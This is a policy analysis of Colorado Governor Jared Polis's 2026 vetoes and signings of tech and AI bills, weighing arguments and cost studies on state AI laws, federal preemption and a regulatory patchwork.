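Polis vetoed twelve bills in 2026, a record for him, and sided with the technology industry on at least five of them, according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026).

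In his letters vetoing AI bills, at least as quoted in the press, Polis objects mainly that the bills are too broad and would lead to the loss of useful products. He had "grave concerns" that the bill on rents would shut out companies whose pricing software draws on several sources of data. He was open to a later bill that separated collusion from other uses of competitors' data, as Denver7's *Reactions to Polis' veto of rent-setting algorithm ban* reports. He wrote that the bill on personalized prices "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices," according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

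Polis also argued that the 2026 Act made the pricing bill redundant. *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports him as saying that the new law would give people more transparency when automated tools lead to an unfair price or wage. That may be true for wages or loan terms, but the bill's sponsors were also worried about the prices of groceries, diapers and plane tickets, and setting those prices is not the sort of consequential decision the Act covers. The Act also mostly requires disclosure, while the vetoed bill would have banned individualized pricing.

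The second truck bill passed the House 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8, and it would have expired in 2031 after a safety study, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). Polis vetoed it on May 28 because it might keep Coloradans from "being on the cutting edge of innovation." Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026) reports that his office had first suggested limiting the requirement to oversized vehicles, school buses and trucks with hazardous loads, but the suggestion was rejected. Even with those changes, Colorado would have had its own rule, so by then Polis objected less to Colorado being alone than to the rule being too broad.

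Polis signed the chatbot law the day after that veto. From January 1, 2027, companies must remind minors that they are talking to a machine and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also take measures to prevent sexually explicit content and emotional dependence, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. Violations can cost $20,000 each, with no overall cap. *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), from the advocacy group Healthier Colorado, calls the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Neither account gives Polis's reasons for signing.

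Perhaps Polis thinks the federal government should set general rules for AI while states may deal with particular harms. States have long licensed therapists and regulated health insurers, and even the White House framework would leave states some power to protect children. California and New York had already passed chatbot laws, so Colorado was not the first. This reading fits well with the bills he signed, but Polis doesn't seem to have made the distinction himself.

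His argument about cost also applies to narrow laws. Chatbots are a clear example of a product that crosses state lines, and a startup that sells one nationally now has to learn Colorado's rules on reminders, crisis referrals and engagement features as well as other states' rules. If the patchwork were his main concern, the chatbot bill would have been a natural one to veto, or at least to sign with another plea to Congress.

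The business news site The Sum & Substance concludes in *Seven signings, five vetoes and one clearer pattern* (2026) that Polis signed technology bills that carried little legal risk and little risk of unintended consequences, and vetoed the others. This simpler explanation accounts for the pricing and truck vetoes and the chatbot law without reference to who should regulate. On this evidence, Polis's preference for national rules affects what he asks of Congress much more than which state bills he signs.

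## Objections to Polis's view, and the evidence on both sides

Polis's critics disagree with him mainly about what states should do while Congress has passed nothing. Some also doubt that a patchwork of state AI laws is as bad as he thinks, though few think fifty different sets of rules would be ideal.

### Critics in both parties

Weiser comes closest to agreeing with Polis. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment* (November 25, 2025), he wrote that the best federal framework "would, in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. But the federal rules would have to be "robust and protective." Without such rules, he thought, a broad moratorium would leave people exposed to harm and might give companies immunity. He also called the Trump administration's threat to withhold money from Colorado unlawful.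 He agreed that Colorado's law needed a lot of work, but wrote that when states adopt problematic laws, "the answer is to improve them."

Weiser and Polis want much the same final arrangement, but Weiser would preempt state law only once federal protection existed, whereas Polis's office was willing to preempt it first.

Rodriguez is less willing to wait for Congress. "We can't just sit around and wait for the feds to do nothing," he told Colorado Politics in December 2025. Representative Brianna Titone, another main sponsor of the 2024 Act, called the ten-year moratorium "crazy." She told KUNC that states should be "laboratories of democracy," meaning that they try out policies that other states and Congress can later copy. In June 2026 she and Rodriguez joined about 200 state lawmakers of both parties in opposing the House proposal to preempt some state AI laws for three years. The lawmakers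 objected that the proposal would override those laws without a federal framework to replace them.

Seventeen Republican governors made a similar objection to the ten-year moratorium in a letter on June 27, 2025. They did not want to give up laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that people must know when they are dealing with AI in exchange for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They praised the rest of Trump's bill and his goal of American dominance in AI, so hostility to the president or the industry can't explain their letter. Polis was closer to the House Republicans on the moratorium than these governors were.

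### How supporters of preemption use Polis's words

Polis is useful to people who want to preempt state AI laws because he is a Democratic governor who criticized one as he signed it. The R Street Institute wrote that his signing statement "read more like it could have been a veto notice." The Reason Foundation focused an article on his office's support for a moratorium.

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican in the US House, and a colleague from New York wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in February 2026, asking him to include Colorado's law in the list of burdensome state laws that Trump's executive order required (Evans 2026). They cited Polis in arguing against the law.

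Evans made two errors in quoting Polis. He quoted the signing statement as warning of a "complex regulatory regime," but Polis wrote "complex compliance regime." Evans may have taken the phrase from the Reason Foundation, which had used it as a paraphrase, although he cites a different article. He also presented the sentence about "a strong national policy" as Polis's own words, but Polis's office wrote it about him in the third person.

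Neither error changes the meaning much, but Evans did change it by leaving out the request for "smart AI protections for consumers" in the same statement from Polis's office. Evans wanted a "minimally burdensome" national framework and thought existing laws already protected consumers from many of the risks. He also asked the Commerce Department to act, while Polis had asked Congress. Polis's words support national rules, but not every kind of preemption for which people quote them.

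### Do differing state laws cost startups much?

Two figures come up repeatedly in this debate: $20,000 per company and 40,000 lost jobs.

The Reason Foundation took the first figure from *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The article lists no funder. The figure originally came from economists working for California, who assumed that a business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time to comply with the state's proposed rules on automated decisions. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

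Rinehart thinks these numbers are too low. He asked three AI models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude's and Grok's estimates ranged from 450 to 730 hours, and ChatGPT's from 80 to 300. These guesses vary ninefold and are weak evidence of what companies actually spend, and Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic." In any case, the $20,000 is the cost of complying with one state's rules, so the company would still have to pay it if Congress adopted California's rules nationwide.

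The second figure comes from *Unintended Costs*, a study by Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) for the Common Sense Institute. Business and community leaders founded the institute, which calls itself a "leading voice for free enterprise," and the study names no funder. The researchers assumed that the 2024 Act would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. With that assumption, a commercial model of the state's economy projected a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030, about a third of them in health care.

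The 1 percent figure is an assumption, which the researchers call highly conservative and say they chose partly because data were scarce. But 1 percent of everything a hospital spends, including nurses' pay, is a lot of money for complying with a law about certain software. When the researchers looked only at software for hiring and managing staff, they assumed a 10 percent increase in what companies spend on such technology. They estimated that this would lead to about $99 million in costs and the loss of roughly 1,500 jobs.

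They also projected that the law could reduce employment by up to 30,359 jobs through its effect on the technology sector. They relied on a finding that the average venture capital deal in Europe shrank by about 40 percent after the European Union's privacy law took effect. When they applied that decline to venture capital in Colorado, they got a loss of 764 jobs. They got the larger number by assuming that the growth of the whole technology sector would fall by 40 percent, which the European finding does not support. In June, after Polis had signed the law's replacement, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) was still circulating a commentary with a figure of 30,000 jobs.

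Both projections cover only Colorado's law and would be the same if no other state had an AI law. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) tried to extend the method to the whole country for the US Chamber of Commerce, and estimated that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs. But the same requirements in every state would be a uniform rule, which is what Polis wants, so their estimate is an argument against a strict law, whether Congress or the states pass it. They also report that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws, but this doesn't show how large those costs are.

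The closest thing to a measurement of what each additional state law costs a startup comes from privacy law. Engine's *Startups need a federal privacy framework that works for them* (2023) reports that startups spend $15,000 to $60,000 or more on each additional state with its own privacy law. Engine estimates that a typical young startup with venture funding has $55,000 a month in resources, so one more state could use up about a week's to a month's money. The figures come from startups, and Engine campaigns for a federal law on their behalf.

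*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, estimated a much larger cost. It put the total cost of fifty state privacy laws to out-of-state businesses at $98 billion to $112 billion a year. However, its model counts what California's law costs a business in Texas even if Texas has no such law. That is a cost of state regulation, but not necessarily of differences between states.

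Suppose a startup sells the hiring program in five states, and complying with the first state's law costs $22,000, close to California's lower estimate. The startup might have to repeat all the work in each of the other four states, or it might be able to reuse four fifths of it.

| Illustration: first-year cost | Costs add up fully | Costs mostly overlap |
|---|---|---|
| First state | $22,000 | $22,000 |
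| Each further state | $22,000 | $4,400 |
| All five states | $110,000 | $39,600 |
| Saving from one federal rule with the same content | $88,000 | $17,600 |

For a company with $2 million in annual revenue, the saving would be 4.4 percent of revenue in the first case and 0.9 percent in the second. Engine's range implies a cost of $60,000 to $240,000 for the four further states, which suggests that less privacy work carries over from state to state than the second case assumes. More work may carry over between AI laws. Arnold & Porter, for example, point to an overlap between Colorado's 2026 Act and Connecticut's rules on employment tools. AI may also do more of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI progress will reduce the cost of some compliance tasks, though regulation can remain costly even then.

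Polis has not commented on any of these studies, as far as news coverage shows. He would probably reply that even $17,600 is a lot for a company with three employees, and that a founder who has to ask a lawyer about five states' laws may not sell in some of those states. Both points are plausible, but they concern small firms, and exempting those firms from state laws would address much of the problem without preemption.

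Better evidence may be available once Colorado's and California's rules are both in force. Researchers could then compare what similar companies spend on compliance under one state's rules and under both. If the second set of rules adds nearly as much cost as the first, Polis is right about the cost of differences between state rules.

### How real is the patchwork?

People who warn of a patchwork of state laws often cite the number of bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states this year. Most bills never become law, and most that pass have little effect on a company selling AI.

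MultiState, which tracks state legislation for clients, reported in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) that states had enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills by late November 2025. Nearly half of the new laws dealt with deepfakes. Only 26 put duties on private developers or deployers, and only five of those were broad, including one that only extended an existing Utah law. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) looked at 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in twelve states, specifically regulated developers or deployers.

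*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

In 2024, R Street had "little doubt" that Colorado's law would lead to copycat measures. Legislators did introduce them, but no state enacted one in 2025. MultiState thought Colorado's own troubles were one reason. New York's Senate has since passed a similar bill and sent it to the Assembly, according to Engine. If many states had copied the 2024 Act closely, companies would have faced more regulation but less of a patchwork.

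States have copied one another more successfully on other subjects. New York amended its law on the most advanced AI models to bring it close to California's, and Illinois then passed a similar law that also requires outside audits from 2028. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that these states are more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than a patchwork of fifty laws. He works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for both federal and state AI safety laws.

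Chatbot laws are a harder case. Brennen counted fourteen in the first half of 2026 and found that most build on California's and New York's. But Engine points out that Oregon's law lets individuals sue, Georgia's covers chatbots built into other products, and Tennessee's makes some kinds of training a felony. In most of these states, a startup could probably use the same notice telling users that its chatbot isn't human, but its legal risk would vary greatly from state to state.

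Hayden concludes from his survey that there is a growing consensus among states rather than a patchwork. The survey mainly shows that states share concerns such as transparency and safety. But a company has to comply with the wording of each law, and laws with the same purpose can still require different things.

Privacy law suggests how far states can go in copying one another's laws. Crenshaw (2026), who opposes the patchwork of state laws, reports that twenty states have comprehensive privacy laws and that most follow Virginia's approach, though California and Maryland are stricter. Engine's *2024 Playbook Privacy* (2024) acknowledges that such copying makes the laws more consistent, but says startups still report spending tens of thousands of dollars on each new one.

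The seller of the hiring program has to learn several sets of rules, but far fewer than fifty. Colorado, California, Connecticut and New York City have rules for such tools. Hayden also lists Illinois, which bars employers that use predictive software from discriminating by race, including through an applicant's zip code.

Polis answered in December 2025 that the patchwork of state laws would grow the longer Congress delayed. It has grown as states keep adding laws, but more slowly than he implied. He would probably reply that narrow laws add up too, and the chatbot laws support this. But he has also advised Colorado to copy larger states, which makes sense only if copying solves a good part of the problem.

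It would help to take a few common products, such as a hiring program and a chatbot, and list everything a seller must change, write or pay for in each state. More counts of laws won't settle this, because a short list would favor the critics even if the number of laws kept rising.

### Does blocking state law bring federal law sooner?

Polis's office said that a pause would let Congress create "a true 50-state solution," but his critics expect the opposite. Weiser points out that social media companies he is suing over harm to children are trying to use an old federal immunity law as a defense. He fears that a long moratorium on AI laws would protect companies in a similar way.

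Past cases are inconclusive. Eight years after California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, Congress still hasn't passed a federal one. That counts against one argument for signing the 2024 Act, that state laws would push Congress to act. But Congress never paused state privacy laws, so this doesn't show what a pause would do. Congress did pause state internet taxes, but that is weak evidence too, because it had never planned a federal tax to replace them.

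The recent record in Congress favors the critics a little. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, supporters of preemption also failed to get it into the annual defense bill in December 2025. Knapp argues that preemption is one of the hardest parts of an AI bill to pass and could keep measures with wider support from passing. Representative Trahan's change of course fits his view. She and a colleague wrote the June 2026 draft with three years of preemption, and that summer they introduced a bill that built on it, the FRONTIER Act. By December, Trahan was backing a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place. Dropping preemption has not yet been enough to get the bill passed, though.

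A better argument for Polis's side, though he hasn't made it himself, is that technology companies might accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state laws, which Congress can offer through preemption. But this argument supports passing preemption and federal rules together, as Weiser wants, rather than starting with a moratorium.

Evans and R Street would rely on existing law to protect consumers in the meantime. Existing law covers a good deal, but without a notice, the rejected applicant in Denver might never learn that a program had scored her. Weiser is more worried about chatbots, and described meeting parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and chatbots.

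Polis might reply that when his office supported the moratorium in 2025, consumers had little to lose from a pause. That reply is weaker now because in May 2026 he signed Colorado's chatbot law, which a moratorium like the one in the House bill would probably have blocked. He presumably thought that children needed protection before Congress acted.

Nobody can test whether a pause would speed up federal law until Congress enacts the pause. The effect on consumers is easier to study. From 2027, if the court allows Colorado to enforce the 2026 Act, the attorney general's office could publish how many people ask for an explanation or a human review and how often the reviewer changes the decision. Coloradans would lose little from a pause in that part of the law if reviewers almost never change decisions, but if they often do, even a three-year pause would leave many people with wrong decisions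 that a review would have corrected.
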